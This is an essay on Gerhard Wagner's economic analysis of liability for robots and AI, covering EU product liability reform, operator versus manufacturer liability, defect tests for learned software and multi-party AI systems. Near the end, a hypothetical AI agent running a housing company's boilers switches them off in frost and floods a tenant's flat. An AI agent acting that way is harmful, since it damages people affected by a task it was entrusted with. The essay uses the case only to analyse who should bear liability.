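# Gerhard Wagner's economic analysis of liability for robots and AI

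## Wagner's two papers and the economics of accident liability

Gerhard Wagner, who holds the chair for private law, commercial law and law and economics at Humboldt University in Berlin, has analysed the economics of liability for robots and AI. He argues that liability for harm caused by autonomous systems should move from the people who use them to the companies that make them. Autonomous systems are machines or programs whose code does not fully determine in advance what they will do in a given situation. When a self-driving car injures a pedestrian, for example, neither the passenger nor the programmers chose the particular manoeuvre that caused the injury.

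Wagner made the case in two papers. According to the programme of the University of Münster colloquium *Liability for Robotics and in the Internet of Things* (2018), he spoke on "Robot liability" on 12 April 2018. The paper appeared in the conference volume, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things* (2019). A year before the talk, the European Parliament had raised the idea of making robots legal persons that could owe damages themselves. In *Robot Liability*, a summary for the Oxford Business Law Blog, Wagner (2018) advised policy makers to concentrate on product liability and leave legal personality for robots aside for now. The second paper, *Liability Rules for the Digital Age*, responds to two legislative proposals that the European Commission published in late September 2022. Wagner (2022) fully supported the proposed revision of EU product liability law but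 doubted that the EU needed the companion directive on AI.

### Three kinds of liability

Suppose a car's brakes fail at a crossing and the car hits a cyclist. Under fault liability, the cyclist can recover damages from the driver only by showing that the driver failed to take reasonable care, say by ignoring a brake warning light. If the driver had the car serviced on time and reacted promptly, the cyclist bears the loss. Under strict liability, the cyclist doesn't have to show a lack of care. In Germany and France, the keeper of a car, who controls it and benefits from it, is strictly liable for traffic accidents, whether a human or a computer was driving.

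The cyclist can claim against the manufacturer under Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive), the EU's first product liability law. The cyclist must prove harm, a defect in the car, and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A car is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

Lawyers usually describe the 1985 Directive as strict liability, but this is accurate only for some defects. If one brake hose leaves the factory with a crack that no reasonable inspection would have caught, the car is defective because it falls short of its own design, and the manufacturer pays however good its quality control was. If every car of the model has only one brake circuit, an injured cyclist has to persuade a court that the design should have been different. Since no car is perfectly safe, the court must ask whether a backup circuit would have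 cost less than the harm it would have prevented. A court judging whether the engineers took reasonable care would ask much the same question. A missing warning about old brake fluid raises the same issue, because the court has to decide which warnings a careful manufacturer would have given.

Wagner therefore calls the defect requirement "just another way of saying" that the manufacturer breached a duty of care. The cracked hose shows that this is not true of every defect. Elsewhere in the same paper, he makes the point specifically about defects of design and instruction, which he considers the most relevant. This narrower claim is probably all he needs, because every copy of a program is the same, so a dangerous error in it will usually be an error of design.

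### What liability is for

Wagner argues that compensating victims, which most people would call the purpose of liability, cannot by itself decide who should pay. Social insurance can cover a victim's hospital bill and some lost wages, private insurance can cover more, and neither needs a lawsuit to establish who did what. If compensation were the only aim, a legislature could leave the job to insurers or, if it still wanted a defendant, choose any solvent one.

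Wagner chooses between possible defendants by considering how liability would affect their behaviour, since people who expect to pay for accidents have a reason to prevent them. A lawyer who thinks tort law exists to make wrongdoers answer to their victims would disagree, because on that view the defendant should be whoever committed the wrong. Wagner also sees a role for compensation. In 2022 he wrote that product liability should both give manufacturers an incentive to take efficient precautions and ensure compensation when their products fall short of reasonable safety. Insurance often excludes pain and suffering, and some victims have very little insurance. These gaps are a reason to make somebody pay, but they do not favour the manufacturer over the driver.

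Wagner takes his own standard from two American scholars. Guido Calabresi, in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), proposed judging accident law by the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them, and the economist Steven Shavell worked out much of the mathematics. The total to minimise has four parts:

- the cost of precautions;
- the expected harm from accidents that happen anyway;
- the cost of bearing risk, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €100,000 weighs more on a cyclist than a certain bill of €100, while an insurer that pools thousands of such chances hardly minds;
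- the cost of courts, lawyers and experts.

The first two make up the core of the theory, which is to choose the level of care that minimises

x + p(x)L

Here x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and L is the loss if an accident happens. More care lowers p(x), but each further euro lowers it by less. The sum x + p(x)L is smallest when the last euro spent on care reduces expected harm by one euro. This is the condition −p′(x)L = 1, where p′(x) is the rate at which the probability changes as care increases.

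The table applies this to the brakes. The numbers are illustrative, they are per car over its lifetime, and L is €100,000.

| Brake design | Care, x | Probability, p(x) | Expected harm, p(x)L | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single circuit | €0 | 0.30% | €300 | €300 |
| Backup circuit | €50 | 0.15% | €150 | €200 |
| Backup circuit and sensor | €100 | 0.11% | €110 | €210 |
| Everything duplicated | €200 | 0.10% | €100 | €300 |

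The backup circuit is worth its price, but the sensor costs another €50 and prevents only €40 of harm. A strictly liable manufacturer bears the full amount in the last column, so it chooses the backup circuit. Fault liability produces the same choice if courts set the standard of care at the backup circuit, because the manufacturer can then either spend €50 and owe nothing, or save the €50 and expect to pay €300.

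Shavell's dictionary entry *liability for accidents* (2008) gives the general result for accidents that both sides can help prevent, and credits its first proof to a 1973 paper by Brown. The various negligence rules all lead to optimal care, and so does strict liability if a victim's own carelessness counts as a defence. The result assumes that courts set the required level of care correctly, which is hard when the product is a new kind of software. Where only the manufacturer can prevent the accident, the court has less to work out under strict liability, because it has to measure the harm but can leave the other figures in the table to the manufacturer.

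### Care and activity level

The two rules lead to different activity levels, the economists' term for how many cars people buy and how far they drive them. Even with the backup circuit, each car causes €150 of expected harm. Under fault liability, a careful manufacturer does not pay for that harm, so the price does not include it. Someone who values the car at €100 more than it costs to build will buy it, leaving society €50 worse off. Under strict liability, the price rises by €150 and that person does not buy the car.

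Shavell explained the mechanism in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) with drivers and pedestrians. Drivers who must pay for every accident will drive carefully and will take a trip only when it is worth more to them than the harm they can expect to pay for. Drivers who are liable only for carelessness can ignore that expected harm when deciding whether to take a trip, as long as they drive carefully. A court could in principle ask whether a trip was worth taking, but it would rarely know enough to decide.

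This causes some trouble for Wagner. He opposes new strict liability for operators, the people who own or use an autonomous system, because they have so little control over what it does, but he concedes that they control how much they use it. He answers that a liable manufacturer can match its price to the intensity of use, much as motor insurers already do. That works only for harm the manufacturer pays for. If product liability in effect imposes only a duty of care, a manufacturer whose cars meet the standard never pays the remaining €150 and has no reason to charge for it by the kilometre.

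For cars, the keeper's existing strict liability fills the gap, and Wagner would leave it in place. A delivery robot is a harder case. French law would cover it under a general strict liability for things, but German law imposes strict liability only for listed sources of danger. A robot outside the German list could cause harm without anyone being negligent, and that harm would not be part of anyone's costs.

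### Liability and innovation

Business groups have long warned that stricter liability will hold back new technology. According to Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), this was their main argument against the revision of EU product liability law. Wagner replies that sparing innovators from liability subsidises dangerous activity, because victims or their insurers pay for the harm. The subsidy is also larger for more dangerous products. In the brake example, an exemption is worth €150 per car to the manufacturer that fits a backup circuit and €300 to the one that does not.

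The better objection to Wagner concerns benefits that a manufacturer cannot charge for. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a self-driving car is worth €100 more to its buyer than it costs to build and causes €150 of expected harm. It also replaces a worse human driver, who would have caused pedestrians €80 of harm without having to compensate them. The car produces a net gain of €30 (100 + 80 − 150), but nobody buys it if the price includes the full €150 of liability.

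The objection is sound, but it is a better argument for paying manufacturers for the benefit than for exempting them from liability for the harm. A payment of €80 per car would get the car sold and, unlike an exemption, preserve the manufacturer's full incentive to fit good brakes. However, governments may find exemptions easier to pass than subsidies, and nobody will know the €80 figure precisely. In countries where keepers are strictly liable, part of the benefit should reach buyers anyway through lower insurance premiums, and the manufacturer can charge for that part.

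How far liability slows innovation in practice is an empirical question, and the economists Alberto Galasso of the University of Toronto and Hong Luo of Harvard Business School have done much of the work on it. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, start from a small model. A firm sells an old product, O, and can do research on a new one, N. Each product brings in an expected profit b before liability and injures someone with probability r, and H is the firm's expected liability cost per injury. Research effort e succeeds with probability e and costs e²/2. The firm does best by choosing

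e* = (b_N − b_O) + (r_O − r_N)H

A rise in H increases research if the new product is safer than the old one, because the second bracket is then positive, and reduces research if the new product is riskier. Liability in this model mostly changes which technologies firms work on, and it stops a very profitable technology only if it is extremely dangerous.

Early evidence goes against a general chilling effect. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) studied large US manufacturers between 1980 and 1984 and found that firms with higher expected liability insurance costs spent more of their resources on research, except where those costs were very high. This is only a correlation, and firms that do a lot of research may make products that attract more claims.

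Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, had a better design. They studied US state laws limiting the liability of health care providers and found that medical device patenting fell in states that passed them. It fell by 15% in states that capped damages for pain and suffering, in data from 1985 to 2005. They argue that doctors with less to fear from lawsuits buy fewer devices that reduce risk. The number of highest-quality patents did not change. The laws protected the providers who use devices, so the study is only indirect evidence about the effects of manufacturers' liability.

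In their 2024 paper, Galasso and Luo studied manufacturers directly. They matched mass lawsuits to the new-product applications that 45 leading device firms filed with the US Food and Drug Administration between 1995 and 2020. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and while one was running, defendants were about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the category under litigation. The decline did not spread to other product categories, and it ended soon after the litigation did. The firms' patenting did not slow, and the devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than the earlier ones.

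The strongest evidence of harm to innovation comes from Galasso and Luo's *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019). Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 under a wave of lawsuits, and patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. DuPont won every case, but its defense took ten years and cost more than $40 million, while its revenue from these implants had been a few thousand dollars. Other suppliers saw this and stopped selling to implant makers.

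Galasso and Luo compared US patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, using applications from 1985 to 1995 and excluding jaw and breast implants, the two products in the lawsuits. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. US firms' implant patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which had easier access to foreign polymers. This suggests that the loss of supply caused the decline. Galasso and Luo estimated the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the injuries those devices might have caused. The published version, Galasso and Luo (2022), also reports a large drop in implant innovation and no significant effect on polymer patenting.

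DuPont's position closely matches the one in the objection, since almost all the benefit of its polymer went to patients and implant makers. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers that took no part in designing or producing the implants. Implant makers stayed liable, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. The exempted suppliers had no influence over how safe an implant was, so Wagner's argument gives no reason to hold them liable, and their exemption is a poor precedent for exempting the companies that design autonomous systems.

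## Whether the manufacturer or the operator should pay

Wagner's case for making the manufacturer pay has three premises:

1. As a system becomes more autonomous, control over its behaviour passes from the operator to the manufacturer.
2. Liability for an accident should fall on the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost, whom Calabresi called the cheapest cost avoider.
3. In a closed system, whose hardware and software come as one package and whose safety functions the operator cannot alter, only the manufacturer can prevent accidents.

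If all three hold, the manufacturer of a closed system should be liable for the harm it causes. Critics mostly dispute how much control operators lose. They also point out that operators can still use a robot less, even when they cannot make it safer.

### How control passes to the manufacturer

In his 2019 paper, Wagner uses German road accidents to illustrate how control shifts from the driver to the manufacturer. Human error caused 88.1% of them, while mechanical failure and poor maintenance caused less than 1%. It therefore makes sense to hold mainly the driver and keeper of a conventional car liable. Once software does the driving, a misjudged gap in traffic is a fault in the software. Wagner compares the occupant of a self-driving car to a bus passenger, whom nobody would hold liable for how the bus is driven. He also points out that identical algorithms operate the whole fleet, so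 the manufacturer can make every car safer with a single correction, which no driver could do. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, likewise find that autonomy tends to shift control from operators to producers.

The accident figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because they record who made the mistake, not who could have prevented the accident most cheaply. If a driver falls asleep and leaves the road, the accident counts as human error even if a €50 alarm would have woken the driver. Manufacturers may already have been the cheapest cost avoiders for some of the 88.1%. This doesn't undermine Wagner's conclusion about autonomous cars, but it makes the difference between them and conventional cars smaller than he suggests.

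Faure (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, considers it outdated to assume that only the manufacturer controls the risk, since software developers and operators may now cause harm too. Wagner counts software developers as manufacturers, so he and Faure disagree only about operators. The operator of a delivery robot, for example, chooses the model, routes and hours, cleans the sensors and installs updates. Wagner would hold operators liable for carelessness in such matters, but he expects their duties to be few. He argues that the manufacturer of a self-driving car must prevent the occupant from influencing how it drives, because allowing this would be far too dangerous. If so, the manufacturer also decides how much control the operator keeps.

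### A delivery robot

In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot causes €1,000 of expected harm a year if no one takes precautions. Better software would cost the manufacturer €200 a year and prevent €600 of the harm. Having someone supervise the robot remotely would cost the operator €150 a year and prevent €100.

| Precautions | Cost | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €1,000 | €1,000 |
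| Supervision only | €150 | €900 | €1,050 |
| Better software only | €200 | €400 | €600 |
| Both | €350 | €300 | €650 |

The best outcome is better software without supervision. A strictly liable manufacturer will choose the better software, because spending €200 on it saves €600 in damages. A manufacturer liable only for defects will do the same if courts treat the lack of that software as a defect, though it then pays nothing for the remaining €400 in damages.

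If the law instead makes the operator strictly liable, and operators cannot tell a safe robot from a dangerous one, the manufacturer has no reason to spend €200 on software that buyers won't pay for. The operator won't spend €150 on supervision to save €100 either, so the total stays at €1,000. Fault liability for the operator does not lower the total, because a court that weighs costs correctly will not require supervision. If a court wrongly requires it and the operator complies, the total rises to €1,050.

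The result changes if the operator knows how safe each robot is. A liable operator would then pay up to €600 a year more for the robot with better software, and the manufacturer needs only €200 to supply it. Both gain from the deal, so the total falls to €600, as it does when the manufacturer is liable. A parcel company with thousands of robots may have enough accident records to make this comparison, but a restaurant with one robot does not.

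Operators also need enough assets to pay damages, or liability gives them too little incentive to prevent harm. Suppose the €1,000 of expected harm is a 1% chance each year of an injury costing €100,000, and better software cuts the chance to 0.4%. An operator with assets of only €10,000 can lose no more than that, so the software reduces its expected loss from €100 to €40. It will not pay €200 for software that saves it €60. A manufacturer with too few assets would have the same weak incentive.

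Compulsory insurance could solve both problems. An insurer that knew each model's accident record would charge €600 less to cover the safer robot, and even the restaurant would notice the difference in premiums. But a new model has no accident record, and a software update can make an old record useless. Wagner's argument is therefore strongest for new products sold to small operators. Which side is liable matters less when operators are large, solvent and well informed.

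### Charging by the kilometre

Even with better software, the robot causes €400 of expected harm a year, which the operator can reduce by using it less. If the robot covers 10,000 km a year, that is €0.04 per kilometre. Wagner proposes pricing by use, which would make the operator pay that amount for every kilometre.

A flat price does not make operators pay for the harm caused by each extra kilometre. Suppose the manufacturer pays for the remaining harm and adds €400 a year to the price of every robot. Once an operator has bought a robot, it pays nothing extra for another kilometre, so it will make a delivery that earns €0.03 per kilometre after its other costs, even though the trip causes €0.04 of expected harm per kilometre. An operator that covers 2,000 km a year causes €80 of expected harm and one that covers 30,000 km causes €1,200, but both pay €400. Some light users will therefore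 decide not to buy a robot.

A charge of €0.04 per kilometre solves these problems if every kilometre is equally dangerous. A connected robot can record its distance, so the charge should be easy to collect. Setting the rate is harder, because a kilometre past a school at eight in the morning carries more risk than one through an industrial estate at night. A manufacturer with good location data could charge more for the school route, but the operator may know about dangers missing from the data, such as a crowded market on Saturdays.

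Operator liability automatically makes operators consider the accident cost of each extra kilometre only if they pay for accidents themselves. Most would buy insurance, and an annual premium of €400, like a flat purchase price, does not rise with each kilometre driven. The practical choice is therefore between a manufacturer and an insurer, and whichever has better data on use can set the better price. Wagner is right that controlling use does not require operator liability, as long as the manufacturer has to pay the remaining €400 in accident costs.

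### The case for operator liability

In 2019 the Commission's Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies took a different starting point from Wagner in its report *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*. It recommended strict liability for operators of technologies that are used in public spaces and can typically cause significant harm. The operator is whoever controls the risk and benefits from the operation. This is close to the traditional reasoning for holding car keepers liable, that a person who exposes others to danger for their own benefit should bear the cost.

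The group recognised that a technology can have two operators. The frontend operator decides to use the technology and gets most of the benefit, like a restaurant that sends out a robot. The backend operator keeps defining the technology's features and provides continuing support, like a company that updates the robot's software every week. The group would have placed strict liability on whichever operator had more control. For a highly autonomous robot, this will often be the software company, so the group's position is closer to Wagner's than the word "operator" suggests.

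Herbert Zech, who also teaches at Humboldt University, gives a second argument in *Liability for AI* (2021). He treats liability as a way to create incentives for controlling risk, and considers strict liability the preferred rule for novel risks. This reasoning fits a technology whose dangers nobody yet understands well, because a court can hardly say which precautions a careful operator should have taken, while a strictly liable operator has a reason to discover them. But Zech also says that liability should follow control, and that social insurance might take its place where nobody can say who controlled the risk. His argument therefore supports strict liability for operators only where they control enough of the risk to learn something useful about it.

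The European Parliament went further in favour of operator liability. In October 2020 it adopted *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, a resolution with a draft regulation for the Commission to take up. The resolution compared the operator of an AI system to the owner of a car, and noted that the operator will often be the first party a victim can identify. For example, a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot may see the restaurant's name on its side but not know who wrote its software.

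The draft made operators of high-risk systems strictly liable. A system was high-risk if its autonomous operation had a significant potential to cause harm at random, beyond what people could reasonably expect. An annex was to list every such system, but the Parliament left it empty. The operator was liable even if it had taken care or the system had caused the harm autonomously, unless the harm was caused by force majeure or the victim (or someone the victim was responsible for) was solely to blame. Damages were capped at €2 million for death and injury from a single operation, even if there were several victims, and at €1 million for property damage and certain economic losses. Frontend operators had to carry liability insurance, although the Parliament acknowledged that insurers lacked historical claims data.

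For all other systems, the draft presumed that the operator was at fault. An operator could rebut this by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed all available updates. These few steps are a fair summary of what an operator can still do about safety.

The Parliament adopted the terms "frontend" and "backend" but made all operators jointly and severally liable, so a victim could claim the full amount from any of them. An operator who paid could recover from the others in proportion to their control. Wagner examined the draft in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In his 2022 paper, he called the backend operator "more or less identical to the manufacturer", provided the manufacturer kept supplying data and services after the sale. But a manufacturer that sells a robot and never updates it is not a backend operator,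 and a separate company that supplies the robot's maps might be one.

The draft's treatment of a manufacturer that was also a backend operator strengthens Wagner's criticism. That company's liability would have fallen under the 1985 Directive, which requires the victim to prove a defect. The restaurant would have been strictly liable for every accident, while the company that wrote and updated the software would have been liable only for defective robots. This is hard to reconcile with the draft's use of control to justify liability. Zech, in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability*, also finds that the draft left manufacturers' responsibility unclear. According to Wagner, lawyers disagreed about whether the 1985 Directive excluded claims under the draft or only took precedence over them.

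Under the draft regulation, a company could also have reduced its liability by changing its business model, without making any robot safer. If it both built and ran its robots, the regulation would have prevailed over the 1985 Directive, making the company strictly liable. If it sold the same robots to restaurants and kept updating them, it would have been liable only for defects.

### Car keepers and recourse

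Wagner called a return of strict operator liability "the worst of all possible outcomes". Yet he would keep strict liability for the keepers of self-driving cars, whose insurers would pay victims and then recover the full amount from the manufacturers. By his own account, the Parliament's basic idea was to extend a modified version of German car-keeper liability to all high-risk AI systems. It is not obvious why a rule acceptable for self-driving cars should be so bad for delivery robots.

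Wagner says that people who cannot prevent harm by taking more care should not be strictly liable. Taken literally, this statement puts the two positions in clear conflict. Neither the occupant of a self-driving car nor most keepers can prevent harm by taking more care. Wagner also argues, more practically, that national law already imposes strict liability for the most dangerous machines and that nothing justifies extending it to less dangerous ones. This is a reasonable objection to strict liability for all AI systems, but the Parliament's draft covered only a list of high-risk systems.

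The keeper rule makes more economic sense than Wagner's principle implies. For the delivery robot, recourse for defects would shift the €600 of preventable harm back to the manufacturer if it left out the better software. The remaining €400 would stay with the operator, who decides how far the robot travels. Each side would pay for the part of the harm it can influence. Recourse would be "full" only for defects, but that is an economic advantage, at least if the insurer charges by distance.

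It all depends on whether recourse works in practice. According to *Reasonable, adequate and efficient allocation of liability costs for automated vehicles*, a case study of German law, the legal scholar Lohmann concluded that insurers' claims against manufacturers would divide the costs fairly between owner and manufacturer. Suppose that insurers recover only a share s of the €600. The manufacturer will then install the €200 software only if

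s × €600 > €200

or, in other words, if insurers recover more than a third of the preventable harm. A large motor insurer might manage this. If it pays €5,000 for one collision, it will not spend €20,000 on experts to prove a software defect, but it will if it has paid for a hundred similar collisions. The insurer of a few delivery robots may never collect enough cases. This is a better reason than lack of control for treating cars and delivery robots differently, though the difference would shrink as the number of robots grew.

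Policymakers in Brussels are still discussing whether victims should be able to claim against one defendant, who could then recover from others. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study published in July 2025, discusses strict liability with a one-stop shop for victims and recourse along the value chain. Such a system makes claims easier for victims, but it gives manufacturers good incentives only if recourse is cheap enough for insurers to use.

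### Formal models

Economists have modelled which combination of rules works best, and the results depend on how many people can still influence the accident. In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) study robots that a human partly controls. Operators and potential victims can each reduce the risk by taking care, and manufacturers can invest in research on safer robots. The paper proposes a rule called "manufacturer residual liability", under which negligent operators and victims bear the cost of accidents that their negligence causes. If both took enough care, the manufacturer pays.

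The delivery-robot example shows the advantage if supervision costs €50 instead of €150. Supervision is then worthwhile because it still prevents €100 of harm. If the manufacturer has to pay for every accident and cannot check whether the operator is supervising the robot, the operator skips supervision to save the €50, and the total cost is €600. Under residual liability, the operator supervises to avoid being negligent, the manufacturer installs the better software, and the total cost falls to €550 (€200 + €50 + €300).

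This is close to Wagner's combination of product liability for manufacturers and fault liability for operators, except that the manufacturer in the model pays the last €300 even if the robot has no defect. Guerra and colleagues conclude that the manufacturer will pass this cost on in its price and that operators will then use robots to the right extent. This follows easily if "use" means the number of robots they buy, but if it means the distance the robots travel, the manufacturer has to charge by the kilometre, as Wagner proposes.

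Alessandro De Chiara and colleagues (2021), in *Car accidents in the age of robots*, model a road that human drivers share with fully autonomous cars. People who buy an autonomous car avoid the effort of driving carefully and shift liability to its manufacturer. In this model, strict liability for both human drivers and manufacturers does better than negligence, because it leads to more efficient research and encourages people to adopt autonomous cars. But the users of those cars no longer pay for accidents, so De Chiara and colleagues recommend that users pay a third party after an accident, to discourage them from travelling too much.

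Shavell (2020) reaches a similar remedy in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, which considers a world where every car drives itself. Wagner cites the paper for the point that users lose control, but its main proposal is a form of strict liability in which damages go to the state. Suppose two cars collide, each owner loses €10,000, and both are strictly liable. If they compensate each other, each ends up €10,000 worse off. But either could have avoided the whole €20,000 loss by staying at home, so both travel too much. If each instead pays the state €10,000 for the other's loss and bears their own, each is €20,000 worse off, which equals the full loss from the accident.

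Wagner's charge per kilometre could have the same flaw. If the two cars come from different manufacturers and each manufacturer pays for the damage to the other car, each will build only €10,000 into its prices for a collision that costs €20,000.

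## Defects, systems with several makers, and the robot as defendant

EU law makes manufacturers liable only for defective products, so Wagner's case for manufacturer liability works only if courts can distinguish a defective program from a sound one involved in an accident. A court can compare a cracked brake hose with the manufacturer's drawings, but it has no equivalent for a driving program that learned its behaviour from data, because nobody wrote down what the program should do at a particular crossing in the rain.

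### Tests for a defect

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than consumers expect. The risk/utility test weighs the cost of a safer design, such as one with a backup brake circuit, against the harm it would prevent. Wagner thinks the risk/utility test is unavoidable, because most people simply expect products to be safe and have never thought about how much safety they want or what it would cost them. If no reasonable precaution would remove a risk, he would weigh the product's benefits against its production costs and the harm it causes.

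A change to a driving program can prevent some accidents but cause others, unlike a backup circuit, which makes a car safer without changing how it drives. Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian in dark clothing, and the manufacturer could have made the program brake more readily for faint shapes. Across the fleet, this change would prevent two collisions with pedestrians a year but cause three equally serious rear-end collisions, because cars would also brake for shadows. A court that considers only the injured pedestrian will probably call the program defective, even though the change would have made the fleet more dangerous.

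In 2018 Wagner criticised two simpler tests. Under the first, a court asks whether a human driver would have avoided the accident. Software avoids many accidents that humans cause but causes some that humans would avoid, so a manufacturer could be liable for a program that is much safer than any driver. Under the second, the court compares the program with its rivals. Wagner objected that only the best program would pass and that every other manufacturer would be liable for all its program's accidents. He could not see how fair competition would survive this.

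The alternative is to judge the program by the record of the whole fleet, an approach Wagner shares with Mark Geistfeld, who teaches tort law at New York University. Geistfeld reasons that one operating system in effect drives every car, so the fleet's performance is the right evidence. In 2017 he proposed that a manufacturer should meet its duty of reasonably safe design if testing before sale shows that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional cars. The manufacturer would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk, which it could do by telling them the car's annual insurance premium. It would stay liable for faulty hardware, programming errors and, with a caveat, hacking.

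The tests give very different results in an illustrative case. Human drivers cause 50 accidents per 100 million km, while the fleets of three makers, A, B and C, cause 8, 10 and 12. Each accident costs €100,000, and a careful human would have avoided half of the accidents the software causes. The table shows how many accidents each maker pays for per 100 million km, assuming no hardware faults or programming errors.

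| Rule | A (8 accidents) | B (10 accidents) | C (12 accidents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker pays if a careful human would have avoided the accident | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Maker pays unless its program is the best | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Maker pays unless its fleet is twice as safe as human drivers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict liability | 8 | 10 | 12 |

Under the human-driver test, A pays €400,000, even though its cars cause 42 fewer accidents than human drivers would. A pays nothing for its other four accidents, even if better sensors could easily have prevented them.

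If only the best program passes, B pays €1 million more than A for causing only two more accidents. A has no liability to reduce, so it has little reason to improve as long as it stays ahead. Courts would also struggle to identify the best program. If two equally safe fleets average 10 accidents per 100 million km, their accident counts over that distance will differ by four or more over 40% of the time, so C's worse record than A's could easily be due to chance.

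Applying Geistfeld's threshold takes less data. Half the human rate is 25 accidents, and a fleet with a true average of 25 would have only about a 0.3% chance of causing 12 or fewer. But once a fleet is below the threshold, liability no longer gives its maker a reason to improve the design. Suppose C could match B's record by spending €50,000 per 100 million km, which would prevent €200,000 of harm. A court applying the risk/utility test to the whole fleet would require the improvement, but a court applying the fixed threshold would not.

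Insurance premiums could restore some of the incentive. If owners' insurers paid for all the accidents, someone driving 15,000 km a year would pay €120 to insure a car from A, €150 for one from B and €180 for one from C, before the insurers' own costs. But where owners are liable to pedestrians only if the owners are at fault, the premium would leave out much of the harm to pedestrians.

Fleet data are also less useful if robots keep learning separately after sale. A delivery robot that learns from its own route may become more dangerous than the others, which makes the fleet's average poor evidence about that robot. A court would have to judge the learning process instead, by asking how often it produces dangerous robots and what preventing this would cost.

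### Strict liability for manufacturers

Strict manufacturer liability would remove the need to decide whether a program is defective. In the example, B pays €200,000 more than A, equal to the extra harm B causes, so Wagner's worry about fair competition does not apply. Each maker saves €100,000 for every accident it prevents, and C makes the €50,000 improvement without a court having to identify it.

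In 2019 Wagner thought strict liability might be appropriate for autonomous systems. By 2022 he considered it premature, though still an option for "a future world dominated by AI systems". He saw mass harm from AI as one possibility in a rather distant future, and thought AI unlikely to cause more harm than systems under human control. He also argued that dropping the defect requirement for AI alone would split product liability in a way that is hard to justify, and that dropping it for every product was not viable.

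The comparison with humans is a weak reason to wait. C's fleet already causes 38 fewer accidents than human drivers would, but C can still prevent two more at a reasonable cost, and strict liability gives it an incentive to do so.

The objection to splitting product liability is stronger. With such a split, a cyclist hit by a car with badly designed brakes would have to prove a defect, while one hit because of bad driving software would not. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, argues that no current theory of tort law could justify strict liability for AI harms alone, and adds that an AI-enabled treadmill does not carry the same risk as an AI demolition robot. Henderson would rely mainly on negligence and product liability, with special legislation for potentially catastrophic activities.

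The economic argument gives a reason to treat some products differently, because courts find it harder to judge learned software than brakes. But this reason applies to products whose designs courts cannot assess, whether or not they contain AI. It would not justify strict liability for a treadmill with a simple program.

Insurance costs are another possible problem, which Geistfeld discusses in the abstract of *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*. Strict liability could reduce risk and still leave the people it protects worse off if the cost of insuring against injury rises by more than the extra safety is worth. For example, a buyer with good health insurance would lose if a robot's extra safety was worth €30 a year to them but added €50 a year to its cost. A pedestrian who never buys a robot gets the extra safety without paying the higher price, so the objection is strongest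 when the buyer is also the likely victim.

### When several companies make one system

A product can have many suppliers and still be a closed system. A company that sells a complete delivery robot is liable for every defective part, including parts it bought from others. The victim can claim against that company without knowing which part failed.

In an open system, which Wagner calls "unbundled", there may be no such company. Suppose a restaurant buys a robot's chassis from one firm, installs navigation software from another and sets the speed limit itself. The robot hits a child, and the chassis, the software and the speed setting are equally likely to be the cause. The child's family cannot show that any one of them more likely than not caused the collision.

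Reversing the burden of proof does not solve this. If each party has to show that its own contribution was sound, all three may succeed. The chassis may stop within the two metres its maker promised, while the software works correctly for any chassis that stops within one metre. Each part meets its specification but the combination is dangerous, so the family gets no compensation.

If none of the three can clear itself, the family can recover damages, but each party has too little incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose each causes one accident a year, costing €90,000, and they split the €270,000 total equally. The software firm could prevent its accident by spending €40,000. This would reduce the total to €180,000 and the firm's share from €90,000 to €60,000. The firm won't spend €40,000 to save €30,000, even though doing so would leave the three parties €50,000 better off overall.

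The line between closed and open systems is not always clear. Wagner would hold the manufacturer of a navigation system liable for errors in its online maps, but not a smartphone manufacturer for the content of apps the user installs. Sometimes a manufacturer also has to anticipate what users will add. In a German case he cites, a motorcycle manufacturer was liable for an accident caused by a fairing the user had fitted.

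### AI agents as a test case

AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human oversight, are often open systems. One firm trains the underlying model, another builds an application around it, and the operator decides what the agent should do and what it may access. Robots can have the same structure. An article about household humanoids on the legal site Mondaq lists several possible defendants: the hardware manufacturer, the model developer, the company that assembled the system, and an owner who gave an ambiguous command.

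Suppose a housing company uses an agent to run its boilers. It tells the agent to keep costs low and lets it switch boilers off without approval. One freezing night the agent does so, the pipes burst, and a tenant's flat floods. Before anyone takes precautions, the expected harm is €1,000 a year per building, and each firm could have reduced it. These numbers are again illustrative:

- The application firm could add a rule that keeps boilers on in frost, at a cost of €20 a year.
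- The housing company could have a caretaker approve every shutdown, at a cost of €150.
- The model developer could train the model to check the weather before acting, at a cost of €300 per building.

Each precaution would prevent the same €800 of harm, so the application firm is the cheapest cost avoider. Wagner's argument works well here if "manufacturer" means the firm that built the heating application, and not automatically the firm that trained the model.

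Now suppose there is no heating application, and the housing company gives a general-purpose agent the password to its boiler controls. Only the housing company, not the model developer, knows that the agent is running boilers, and the caretaker's approval is now the cheapest precaution. Wagner's comparison with a bus passenger fails here, because people buy a general-purpose agent to tell it what to do.

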